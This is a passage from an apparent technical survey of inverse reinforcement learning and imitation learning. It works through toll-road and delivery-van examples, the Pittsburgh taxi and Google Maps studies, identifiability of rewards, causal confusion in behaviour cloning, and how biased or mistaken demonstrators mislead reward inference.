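The observed totals are averages over the demonstrations, and the expected totals are averages over the trajectories that the current weights predict. If both weights start at zero, the model predicts an even split between the roads, with an average of 0.5 tolls and 25 minutes a trip. The driver averages 0.8 tolls and 22 minutes. The program raises the penalty per minute, m, lowers the penalty per toll, c, and predicts again, repeating this until it predicts the toll road 80 per cent of the time. If it changes both weights with the same step size, it ends with m ≈ 0.137 and c ≈ −0.014, as if the driver slightly enjoyed paying tolls. Weights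 of m = 0.2 and c = 0.61 would fit the trips equally well, because the trips give only one equation for two unknowns.

At the solution, the expected and observed totals are equal, so Abbeel and Ng's performance guarantee also applies. When each action has a certain outcome, the search also can't get stuck at a local optimum that is worse than the best solution.

The expected totals are hard to compute because the number of possible routes grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoided listing every route by working through the map twice. The backward pass starts at the destination and gives each state the sum of exp(reward) over all routes from there to the destination. The probability of an action is the share of its state's sum that comes from routes that begin with that action. The forward pass starts at the origin and uses these probabilities to work out how often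 the driver would visit each state. The program has to repeat both passes every time it changes the weights.

The 2008 formula is only an approximation when actions have random outcomes. A later version, maximum causal entropy IRL, measures only the randomness in the expert's choices, not in their outcomes. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

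### The taxi drivers of Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tried the method on GPS records they collected over 12 weeks from 25 Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh. The records covered more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. Their model of the road network had over 300,000 states, one for each road segment, and 900,000 actions. They described a route by 22 totals, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns.

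They divided the records into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30 per cent as too short, too circular or too noisy. They used a fifth of the rest for training and kept 7,403 trips for testing. The weights therefore came from about 1,850 trips, far fewer than one might expect from the mileage. Four models then predicted the route of each test trip from its start and end.

| Model | Average share of route distance predicted | Trips with at least 90% predicted |
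|---|---|---|
| Fastest route, from road speeds | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Action by action | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum margin planning looks for a reward under which the demonstrated route scores clearly higher than every other route. This works badly when drivers are inconsistent, because there may be no single reward that does this. The action-by-action model assumes that drivers are Boltzmann-rational at each junction, rather than over whole routes. If three equally good routes lead from A to B and two of them begin with the same turn, the maximum entropy model gives each route a probability of one third, while the action-by-action model gives 50 per cent to the route with its own first turn and 25 per cent to each of the other two.

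Most of the improvement came from learning any weights at all. The maximum entropy model predicted 6.4 percentage points more of the distance than the fastest-route model, but only about one point more than the action-by-action model. Having probabilities for whole routes also let Ziebart and colleagues estimate, from the first part of a trip, which of five destinations a driver was heading for, since an efficient route to one destination is often a strange way to reach another.

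### A probability for every reward

The methods so far return one set of weights or a collection of policies, and neither shows how much the evidence leaves open. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculated a probability for every possible reward function instead. They start from a prior, which states how plausible each reward is before any demonstrations. They then assume that the expert chooses action a in state s with probability

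P(a | s, R) ∝ exp(α Q\*(s, a, R)),

where Q\* is the total reward, under R, from taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards. The number α expresses confidence in the expert's skill. At zero the choices are random, and as α grows they become optimal. Multiplying the prior by the probability of every recorded action gives the posterior, which states how plausible each reward is after the demonstrations.

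The toll road example, with α equal to 1, shows how much evidence extra trips add. Suppose the driver takes the toll road on eight trips out of ten. A driver with 10m − c = ln 4 is about seven times as likely to do this as one who is indifferent between the roads, so the driver could still be indifferent. If the driver takes the toll road on 80 trips out of 100, that ratio rises to more than 200 million.

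The prior lets a person add knowledge that isn't in the recordings. It can favour rewards close to zero if most states probably don't matter, or a few high rewards among many low ones if the task is to reach a goal. For a dungeon game, Ramachandran and Amir used a prior under which similar situations have similar rewards, because whether a door is locked makes no difference once the player has the treasure. They also showed that when the expert's policy is optimal and fully known, Ng and Russell's linear programme returns the most probable reward under one particular prior. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended this result to most IRL algorithms that existed by then.

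A user who needs a single reward function can take the average of the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the best policy for this average reward also has the smallest expected loss under the posterior. On random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, their method came closer than Ng and Russell's to both the true reward and the best policy. The experts in these tests were two slightly suboptimal programs, one that had stopped learning early and one that planned a little less far ahead than the task required.

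The disadvantage is the amount of computation. No formula gives the average, so the program takes a long random walk through possible rewards, visiting each in proportion to its probability. Every step needs Q\*, and computing Q\* means solving a planning problem. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, reduces the work by keeping the last optimal policy and planning again only when a change in the reward makes some other action better. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a program that walks through possible values of Q\* instead and calculates the reward from them, which takes much less computation than planning.

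### Learning against a classifier

Repeated planning also slowed down the other methods. *Apprenticeship learning using linear programming* (2008) reformulates Abbeel and Ng's problem so that a standard solver can handle it directly, which was up to 100 times faster than earlier methods in experiments. But large environments often have no table of transition probabilities to plan with. Ho and Ermon also questioned, in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), why anyone who only wanted a policy should first work out a reward.

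Ho and Ermon proved that running IRL and then training a policy on the resulting reward is equivalent to looking for a policy that visits state-action pairs about as often as the expert does. If the program may choose any reward, the frequencies match exactly. An exact match would be harmful with limited data, since the policy would have to avoid everything the expert happened not to do in the recordings. Ho and Ermon therefore used a looser measure of similarity, which led to the method their paper is named after, Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning (GAIL).

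GAIL trains two networks against each other. The policy acts in the environment and produces state-action pairs, and the discriminator learns to distinguish these pairs from the expert's. The policy then takes a small reinforcement learning step towards behaviour that the discriminator classifies as the expert's, and the cycle repeats. GAIL never solves a complete planning problem for a fixed reward.

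Suppose the policy takes the toll road half the time and the expert takes it 80 per cent of the time. A perfect discriminator, shown equal numbers of trips from each, gives a toll-road trip a probability of 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5), or 62 per cent, of being the expert's, and a free-road trip 29 per cent. The policy therefore moves towards the toll road. Once it also reaches 80 per cent, the discriminator gives every trip 50 per cent, so its output no longer favours either road. GAIL ends up with a policy but no reward function, which is why *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) does not fully count it as inverse reinforcement learning.

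Fu, Luo and Levine's adversarial IRL, or AIRL, changes the discriminator so that a reward remains at the end. Its output must have the form

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)),

where π is the current policy, whose probabilities the program knows, and f is the part that it learns. For a perfect discriminator on the toll road, exp(f) has to equal the expert's own probability. So f is ln 0.8 for the toll road and ln 0.2 for the free one, whatever the policy does. The difference is ln 4, the same number that maximum entropy IRL found.

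In longer tasks, f also includes an action's later consequences, which depend on the map. AIRL therefore splits f into a reward for the state and a term for how promising the next state is compared with the present one. After training, the programmer keeps only the reward, which is meant to carry over to a new map.

Ho and Ermon reported that GAIL beat competing methods by a wide margin on simulated physical tasks, with various amounts of expert data. They also wrote that compounding error is not an issue for IRL, because it evaluates whole trajectories rather than single steps. But Simchowitz and colleagues' later result on exponential errors also covers IRL from recordings alone. GAIL can avoid these errors because its policy practises in the environment and learns to correct its own mistakes. It needs fewer demonstrations but more practice, which works well in a simulator but may be a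 poor choice for a physical robot that can break. Training two networks against each other is also delicate, and Parr called such systems "fiddly".

### Every road in Google Maps

The largest published application of IRL to a real-world problem, as of 2023, was again predicting which route a driver will choose. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) describes a model of the world's roads with 200 million states. Training used 110 million routes, taken from two weeks of trips by people using the app's navigation. The largest reward function had 360 million parameters, and the final training run took the equivalent of 1.4 years on one graphics processor.

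Barnes and colleagues compared their model's routes with the predicted fastest route, adjusted by penalties that engineers had set by hand for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the driver's entire route. In relative terms, accuracy rose by 15.9 per cent for driving and 24.1 per cent for mopeds and other two-wheelers. For driving worldwide, the share of routes predicted exactly rose from 43 to 50 per cent. They report that they applied the policy at large scale in Google Maps.

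Learning a reward suited this problem better than learning a policy. The best turn at a junction depends on the destination, so a policy would need different instructions for every destination. The reward for each road segment is the same wherever the driver is going, so Google could compute the rewards once, store them, and use a fast search algorithm to find the best route for each request.

Planning again took the most computation. Barnes and colleagues' algorithm considers many routes for the first few steps, then assumes that the driver takes the best route for the rest of the way. With ten such steps, it trained 70 per cent faster than maximum entropy IRL and predicted routes slightly better. They suggest that this may be closer to how people choose, comparing nearby options and relying on a rough idea of the rest.

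However, the choice of algorithm made little difference to accuracy. In tests on nine cities, the hand-set penalties predicted 42.7 per cent of driving routes exactly. Learned weights on general features, such as distance and road type, raised this to 45.5 per cent. Adding a separate parameter for every road segment and a neural network raised it to 50.3 per cent. With the same reward function, Bayesian and maximum entropy IRL reached 49.9 and 50.1 per cent.

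The parameters for individual roads are also why such a model needs so many demonstrations, since it can learn about a street only if people had the chance to drive there. Some of these parameters correct errors in the map and reflect little about drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because of a gate that never closes. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model learned a large positive reward that cancelled the error.

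The drivers in this dataset were using a navigation app, so some of their choices may reflect the app's earlier advice rather than their own preferences. Barnes and colleagues also acknowledge that, even after filtering out poor routes, the model will learn some rewards that don't reflect what travellers want. The team trained a separate model for each region, and each model predicted routes less well outside its own region.

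## Why the same demonstrations fit many goals

A reward function is *identifiable* from some kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would leave only one candidate. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) traces the question of identifiability from behaviour back to 1964, when Kalman asked whether an observer of optimal behaviour could recover the coefficients of the cost function behind it. When a learner fails to recover a person's reward, more demonstrations of the same kind will help if it had too few, but no number will be enough if the reward isn't identifiable from them.

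### More trips, or a different road

The driver's choice of the toll road on 80 per cent of trips gives one equation, 10m − c = ln 4, for two unknown weights, which measure how strongly the driver wants to avoid a minute of travel (m) and a toll (c). More trips on the same two roads make the estimate of the right-hand side more precise. The standard error, or typical size of the mistake in that estimate, is 0.25 after 100 trips and 0.025 after 10,000. But m can still rise by any amount without changing the predicted choices, as long as c rises by ten times as much.

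Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general result of this kind for rewards that are weighted sums of known features. The squared error in the weights falls roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Their measure of error excludes changes in the weights that don't affect behaviour, so the guarantee doesn't cover the direction in which m and c rise together.

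Now suppose the driver also makes a different trip, on which a toll road with the same charge saves only 5 minutes, and takes it half the time. Even odds mean that

5m − c = ln 1 = 0.

Subtracting this from the first equation gives 5m = ln 4, so m ≈ 0.28 and c ≈ 1.39. The driver treats a toll like a five-minute delay. The calculation assumes that the driver values time and money the same way on both trips and chooses just as consistently on each.

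For a toll road that saves two minutes, the weights the program found from the first road alone, m ≈ 0.137 and c ≈ −0.014, predict that the driver will pay 57 per cent of the time. The weights corrected using the second equation predict 30 per cent.

A second road that saved 10 minutes would only repeat the first equation. One that saved nine minutes would give a new equation, but it would be so similar to the first that the error in m would be about five times as large as with the five-minute road. More generally, Cao and colleagues warn that two environments may identify a reward in theory but still be too alike for a learner with imperfect estimates to recover it.

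### Changes that leave the behaviour alone

The all-zero reward fits any optimal expert. But a Boltzmann-rational driver with an all-zero reward would choose roads at random, so that reward no longer fits the toll-road trips once the learner assumes such a driver. The same is true of any other constant reward in a task that never ends.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged. If the delivery firm doubles its rewards, the ring road scores 14 and the school route 6, and the van still takes the ring road. A Boltzmann-rational driver would choose the better route more consistently if the rewards were doubled, so the frequency of each choice gives some information about scale, but only relative to the consistency that the learner assumes. If the learner doubled the confidence parameter α in the toll-road example from 1 to 2, its estimates of both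 weights would halve, and a toll would still be worth five minutes.

A less obvious change is *potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, introduced for designers who want to guide a learning program with extra rewards. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Suppose the delivery firm gives the school street a potential of 20 and every other place a potential of 0, with no discount. Entering the school street used to bring −6, which was −1 for the move and −5 for the school, and it now brings +14. Going on to the shop used to bring +9 and now brings −11. The route still totals 3 and the ring road still totals 7. Anyone who read the new table of rewards might conclude that the firm likes its vans to drive past schools.

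The totals don't change because the potential that a move adds on arrival is taken away again on departure. Over a whole trip, everything cancels except the potentials of the first and last states, and the last is zero if the designer gives the end of the task a potential of zero. Every policy that starts from s₀ therefore has its total changed by the same amount, −Φ(s₀). In lecture slides on the paper, Klassen (2016) sets out the proof for a single choice. If Q(s, a) is the total reward from taking action a in state s and behaving optimally afterwards, then after shaping

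Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

The potential doesn't depend on the action, so the differences in value between actions stay the same. A Boltzmann-rational expert, whose choices depend only on those differences, therefore also behaves exactly as before.

Ng, Harada and Russell showed that, apart from rescaling, potential-based shaping is the only change to the reward that leaves the best behaviour unchanged in every environment. Klassen's slides quote an example from Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), who rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. With a potential-based reward, the penalty for riding away would have cancelled the reward for riding towards the goal on each circle.

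The states an expert never visits are another source of ambiguity. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly which changes to the reward can't be detected from each of various kinds of data. With recordings of an optimal expert, the rewards in unvisited states can take almost any value, as long as they don't make it worthwhile to go there. This is why an optimal driver's trips by the ring road show only that the school penalty is more than 1.

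A Boltzmann-rational driver tries every road eventually, so unlimited data would reveal this penalty. The driver would pass the school on about one trip in 56 if the penalty were 5, and about one in 180 million if it were 20. With the larger penalty, the reward is identifiable in theory, but no delivery firm could collect enough data to identify it.

### What a second environment adds

Cao and colleagues counted how much a single policy leaves open. They assumed an expert who maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness, which leads to choices of the Boltzmann kind, and a learner who knows the size λ of that bonus. In a task with 100 states and four actions, a reward for each state and action consists of 400 numbers. The policy supplies only 300 independent ones, because the four probabilities in each state must add up to 1. That leaves one unknown per state. The learner can choose any value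 v(s) for every state, and exactly one reward will then reproduce the expert's policy:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)],

where E[v(s′)] is the average value of the next state. The last two terms are potential shaping with Φ = −v, averaged over where the action leads. An action may be attractive in itself or because of what comes next, and one policy in one environment can't separate the two.

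They also proved that behaviour in two environments is enough to determine the reward up to a constant, if the reward is the same in both and their transition probabilities or discount factors differ enough. The 100-state task would then give 400 equations for 200 unknown values. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) provides an exact test of whether two environments differ enough, and extends it to three. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) applied the idea to a program that acts for a person in a series of tasks and receives a new demonstration whenever its behaviour surprises that person. Each new demonstration therefore comes from a task in which the earlier ones did not determine how to act.

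A deadline can sometimes replace the second environment. At the last step, only the immediate reward and the reward for the final state matter, so changes in behaviour as time runs out help separate present from future rewards. Cao and colleagues describe a simple case where actions have deterministic outcomes, the learner knows the final reward, and the reward for each action doesn't change over time. If the expert can also stay in the starting state and reach every other state within d moves, watching how the policy changes over d + 1 steps is enough.

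These results depend on a correct model of how the expert weighs the future. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) shows that with the wrong discount factors, the set of rewards that fit the behaviour may not contain the true one. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) points out that nearly all the earlier theory assumes people discount the future at a constant rate. In 2026, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extended the identifiability results from finite to continuous state and action spaces.

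### When the ambiguity does harm

Many users don't need the one true reward. Skalse and colleagues consider data sufficient if all the rewards that fit it would give the same answer in the intended use. Nearly every kind of data they studied is sufficient for computing an optimal policy for the task and environment in which the expert was recorded. The delivery firm, for example, can use the shaped reward with +14 for the school street, and its van will still take the ring road.

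A new environment is a much harder test. Potential shaping is harmless there if the program calculates it from the state the van actually reaches. But a reward stored for each state and action, like the f(s, a) above, depends on where each action led on the old map, so it may send the van to the closed exit.

Skalse and colleagues proved an extreme version of this for rewards that may depend on the state an action leads to. If the transition probabilities for an action in some state change, then for any number you choose, there is a reward function that fits the old data perfectly and whose average for that action in that state equals that number under the new probabilities. This could affect a robot that learns a reward in a simulator slightly different from the real world. The result doesn't hold for rewards that depend only on the present state, or only on the state and action, but those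 still have the other ambiguities.

Stronger optimisation can do harm even on familiar roads. If a toll road saves no time, a Boltzmann-rational driver with the first set of weights, under which tolls are very slightly enjoyable, would choose it 50.3 per cent of the time. A navigation program that maximised the same reward would choose it every time. The real driver, for whom a toll is as bad as five minutes' delay, would avoid it on four trips out of five. The mistaken preference for tolls barely affects the modelled driver's choices, but it determines the program's choice whenever the routes are otherwise equal.

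A program that must act in a new environment without further data needs a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit the demonstrations. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, describe three existing approaches. The program can use any reward that fits, which is often too optimistic. It can guard against the worst one, which may be too cautious and is hard to compute. Or it can average over them, which requires a prior. They found that the usual "neutral" prior, with every reward between −1 and 1 equally likely, favours some policies over others before any demonstrations are observed. Their correction makes all policies equally likely at the start, and the program then plans with the average of the rewards that fit. This is a sensible way to guess, but it adds no information about what the expert wants.

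### Braking because the light is on

Behaviour cloning has a similar problem, although it doesn't infer a reward. It has to identify which parts of a scene the expert was responding to. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The rule "brake when the light is on" predicts the driver's recorded actions very well, but the light comes on only after the car has begun to brake, so a policy that waits for it doesn't brake for a pedestrian. A policy trained with the dashboard covered drives well.

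One experiment compared two sets of policies on two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. One set received only the usual information, while the other also received the expert's previous action, which appeared in the games as a small symbol on the screen. Both sets learned to predict held-out expert actions almost perfectly. But the policies with the extra information needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never matched them. In Pong, they predicted the expert's moves more accurately than the other policies but played worse.

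De Haan and colleagues cite a similar result from earlier work by Wang and others, which used a driving simulation based on the video game GTA V. A policy that was given the car's recent path predicted held-out driving better than one that wasn't. But when it drove, it covered about half the distance, needed more than twice as many interventions, and had nearly twice as many collisions, although the collision counts varied widely. A car's recent path shows what the driver was just doing, and drivers mostly keep doing it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and describes it as widespread.

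More demonstrations help only if they include enough moments when the two explanations disagree. In the brake light example, they disagree briefly, when the driver starts to brake, and an extra hour of ordinary driving contains few such moments. De Haan and colleagues instead trained one network that could act on any subset of its inputs, then tried different subsets in the environment to see which scored best. On the two control tasks, this found the right inputs within tens of trial runs. They could also ask the expert about situations where the subsets led to different actions, which took far fewer questions than DAgger, though it didn't work for the Atari games. The method depends on first separating a scene into distinct factors, and they tested it only in fairly simple simulations.

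Learning a reward doesn't avoid the problem. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), researchers found the same confusion in rewards learned from people's comparisons of robot trajectories, even with many comparisons. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024), Peng, Li and colleagues learned rewards from demonstrations using every variable in a simulated scene. When they moved the goal or the objects, the results were about as poor as a random baseline's.

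As with rewards, the ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot that learns to make coffee in a kitchen where the cup always stands beside a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, which works until somebody moves the bowl.

### A million robot recordings

Open X-Embodiment, a collection of robot demonstrations from many laboratories, contains more than a million recordings. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, tested three policies trained on it in a simulator. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently went to pick up a can of Coke. The training data included both tasks, but in recordings from different laboratories, and the policies had apparently learned to choose the task from the scene's appearance. In a test on a real robot, the team trained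 a policy on demonstrations of one task filmed from one camera position and demonstrations of a second task filmed from another. When they gave the instruction for the second task with the camera in the first position, the robot carried out the first task.

Xing and colleagues blame the structure of the data. Each laboratory films a narrow range of tasks from a few angles, and different laboratories' recordings hardly overlap. For two collections with nothing in common, they measure how much an irrelevant factor, such as camera angle, gives away about a relevant one, such as the instruction, by

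4 / (C + 4),

where C is the total variety within the collections, measured in bits. If each collection has one angle and one instruction, C is 0 and the measure is 1, so the angle gives away the instruction completely. With four equally common angles and four equally common instructions in each, C is 8 and the measure falls to one third. If both collections used the same angles equally often, it would be zero. More recordings from the same set-ups change none of these numbers. The team reduced the problem in existing data by altering the recordings to add variety and make the collections more alike.

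*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) found that robot policies built on different vision-language models differ greatly in how readily they learn visual shortcuts, and that a training method that discourages these shortcuts often eliminates them. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*, trained policies to predict the parts of a future scene that matter for the task. Their policies succeeded on 69.1 per cent of trials in LIBERO-Plus, a test with altered scenes, 11.4 percentage points above the best alternative they tried. A policy can also rely too much on the words of an instruction. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes policies that, given a familiar instruction, reach for where the object was in training.

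In November 2026, Guo, Dong and colleagues still called this family of failures "a standing hazard of imitation learning" in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*. They noted that some researchers blame the feedback between a policy's actions and its later inputs rather than causal confusion, and that each known case has needed its own remedy. However, some systems now do very well on the altered scenes. In their tests on selected tasks, OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra reached 99.6 per cent on LIBERO-Plus with careful prompting alone.

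Guo and colleagues studied a problem that no amount of data can fix. They wanted a small network to correct a large robot model by learning from moments when a human operator took over. The network's target was the operator's action minus the large model's action. If the network receives the large model's action as input, it can cancel that term, and it then has to learn the operator's entire behaviour from a few takeovers. They proved that this version of the problem is equivalent to ordinary behaviour cloning, so they withheld the large model's action from the small network. With two hours of human data, success at plugging a connector into a real socket rose from 10 to 53.3 per cent.

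## When the demonstrator errs, holds false beliefs or is teaching

Inverse reinforcement learning needs a model of how people act on what they want. The toll-road estimates were based on the assumptions that the driver knows both roads, usually picks the better one, and drives as if nobody were watching. All of these assumptions may be false for a real driver. Observing more trips won't correct a wrong assumption, and it can lead a program to assign a higher probability to a wrong answer.

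### Careless or indifferent

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, name three models that most IRL algorithms rely on: the expert is optimal, is Boltzmann-rational, or maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness. In the Boltzmann-rational model, the *rationality parameter* β (the α of Ramachandran and Amir) sets how consistently the expert chooses the better option. A learner can infer only the product of β and the reward from the expert's choices, so a careless driver with a strong preference can look the same as a careful one who is nearly indifferent. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a learner that assumes the wrong β recovers the expert's reward multiplied by a constant.

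This matters when a program adds up the rewards of several people, but not when it plans for one person. Suppose two commuters want the same things, but one is distracted and takes the toll road on 60 per cent of trips, while the other takes it on 90 per cent. If the program used the same β for both, it would infer that the toll road is worth ln 1.5 = 0.41 to the first and ln 9 = 2.2 to the second, so the distracted commuter would count for less than a fifth as much.

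### A road that isn't closed

False beliefs are a more serious problem. Suppose the driver for whom a toll is as bad as a five-minute delay wrongly thinks the toll road is closed. The driver takes the free road every time, although it is ten minutes slower. A program that assumes the driver knows the toll road is open can explain this only by a dislike of tolls.

Suppose the program already knows how much the driver minds a minute of travel. A driver who knew the road was open would take the free road on 20 per cent of trips under the true penalty for tolls, and on 94 per cent if a toll were as bad as 20 minutes of travel. Each trip on the free road multiplies the odds in favour of the larger penalty by 4.7, and ten trips multiply them by more than five million. The program would then avoid a toll road that saved the driver 15 minutes.

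If the program's model also included the possibility that the driver thinks the road is closed, ten trips would favour that explanation over the 20-minute penalty by less than two to one. That would still leave the explanation uncertain, but the program could tell the driver that the road is open and observe the next few trips.

People often hold false beliefs of this kind. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) cites research showing that people underestimate the effects of inertia on moving objects. It also notes that when someone steers a robot arm with unfamiliar controls, the robot can infer the wrong goal from the clumsy movements. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to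 take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but the same behaviour would also fit a student who overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

### Choosing differently tomorrow

Some people's choices are inconsistent over time. Shah and colleagues describe someone who prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but takes the $100 when the 30 days are up. A constant discount factor can't produce this reversal, because one day's delay always shrinks a reward by the same proportion. *Hyperbolic discounting* can produce it. One common version divides a reward by 1 + kD, where D is the delay in days. With k = 0.2, the $100 and $110 are worth $14.29 and $15.28 today, so the person prefers the $110. Thirty days later they are worth $100 and $91.67, so the person takes the $100.

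A person may or may not foresee such a reversal. In Shah and colleagues' simulations, a naive agent sets off for a large reward but stops at a smaller one on the way. A sophisticated agent expects to be tempted and takes a longer, more dangerous route to avoid the smaller reward. A program that assumed near-optimal choices would conclude that the naive agent preferred the smaller reward and the sophisticated agent disliked it.

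*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) addresses this by including such biases in the model. It uses Bayesian inference to estimate a person's preferences and biases, such as hyperbolic discounting, at the same time. This depends on the model including the right bias. Shah and colleagues point out that a program that attributed the student's late nights to hyperbolic discounting might conclude that the student enjoys writing at night, and delete the paper so that the student could write it again.

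A bias that the program knows about can even be useful. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes a case where a rational agent avoids a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so its behaviour gives no information about them. An over-optimistic person risks the hole to reach the larger reward. Uncertainty about the facts can also help. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) analyses people who must choose between two options without knowing all the facts, where the preference to be learned is which kind of mistake they think is worse. This preference is easier to identify when the facts are less certain, even if the person doesn't decide optimally, because someone with conclusive evidence doesn't have to choose which mistake to risk.

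### A planner and its opposite

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a program could not work out both a person's biases and their goals just by watching them, however long it watched. They describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is the person's reward function, and the *planner* p, which includes all the person's biases, turns a reward function into a policy. They assume that the program already knows the person's policy π in every situation, so more data would add nothing. The program has to pick the right pair from all those for which p(R) = π.

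1. Behaviour alone rules out no reward function. For any R, there is a planner that ignores R and always returns π.
2. Scientists usually deal with such a surplus of explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Running the planner on the reward gives π, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than π itself.
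3. Some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than π. One combines the planner that always returns π with a reward of zero everywhere. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the largest immediate reward.
4. The pair that people would consider reasonable is more complex, because it must specify how biased the person is in each situation.
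5. A program that prefers simple explanations will therefore prefer the absurd ones.

They also show that every pair has an opposite that fits equally well. The delivery driver might be rational and have the firm's rewards of −1 for a move, −5 for the school street and +10 for the shop. Or the driver might have rewards of +1, +5 and −10 and always choose the route with the lowest score. The ring road then scores −7 and the school route −3, so the driver still takes the ring road. The second explanation needs only two extra minus signs. A van that adopted the second reward function and planned competently would avoid the shop and drive past the school as often as it could.

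The fourth step is the weakest, and Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture. In support, they cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and ask why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable pair would have to include such details. They add that judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, and even with the order of the questions. They prove the other steps, assuming a programming language in which the operations used are short. Even if the fourth step is wrong, simplicity still can't be used to choose between a reward function and its negative.

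Observing the person on a second road could resolve the ambiguity between minutes and tolls, but this result holds even when the program has already seen the person on every road.

### Assumptions that rule out the opposite

People do infer each other's goals, and they often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. They call these assumptions *normative* because they concern what counts as a sensible goal or a mistake.

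Their example is a hand of poker in which Alice holds very strong cards and Bob is betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want money and call because the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and call because she takes his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. In this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites. An observer who could see her reasoning might be able to tell whether she was judging by the cards or by Bob's behaviour. But this assumes that the observer knows what each part of her reasoning refers to, which is much harder to work out with a brain than with a labelled computer program.

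Shah and colleagues tested two other assumptions, each combined with the assumption that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. Consistent planning isn't enough by itself, because someone could consistently choose the worst option. One version of their program therefore also received some tasks with known rewards, from which it could learn the person's biases. The other began by imitating an optimal planner, then adjusted both the planner and the rewards to fit the demonstrations.

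The tests used 12 simulated demonstrators on random 14-by-14 grids. Each method received 8,000 demonstrated policies, and the version with known rewards used 7,000 of them to learn the planner. The table gives the reward a robot would earn by planning with the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum. The first four methods used a neural network as the planner, and the last used an exact planning algorithm.

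| Demonstrator | Assumed optimal | Assumed Boltzmann | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, starting near optimal | Exact planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Boltzmann | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Naive discounter, with noise | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Overconfident, with noise | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |
| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

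Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average. When the program learned the planner and the rewards together without starting near an optimal planner, it earned only 2.6 per cent, so the better results depended mostly on the assumption of near-optimality.

Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning biases was small compared with the loss from using a neural network as the planner. This conclusion holds for the optimal demonstrator, with which the exact planner reached 98.1 per cent. But the learned planners did better on average, because the exact one failed badly with some noisy demonstrators. All these results come from simulation, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that real people may have different biases in different tasks, which would undermine the assumption behind both versions.

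A person may also improve during the recording. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on human suboptimality assumed a fixed policy, and studies how to infer the preferences of someone who is still learning the task.

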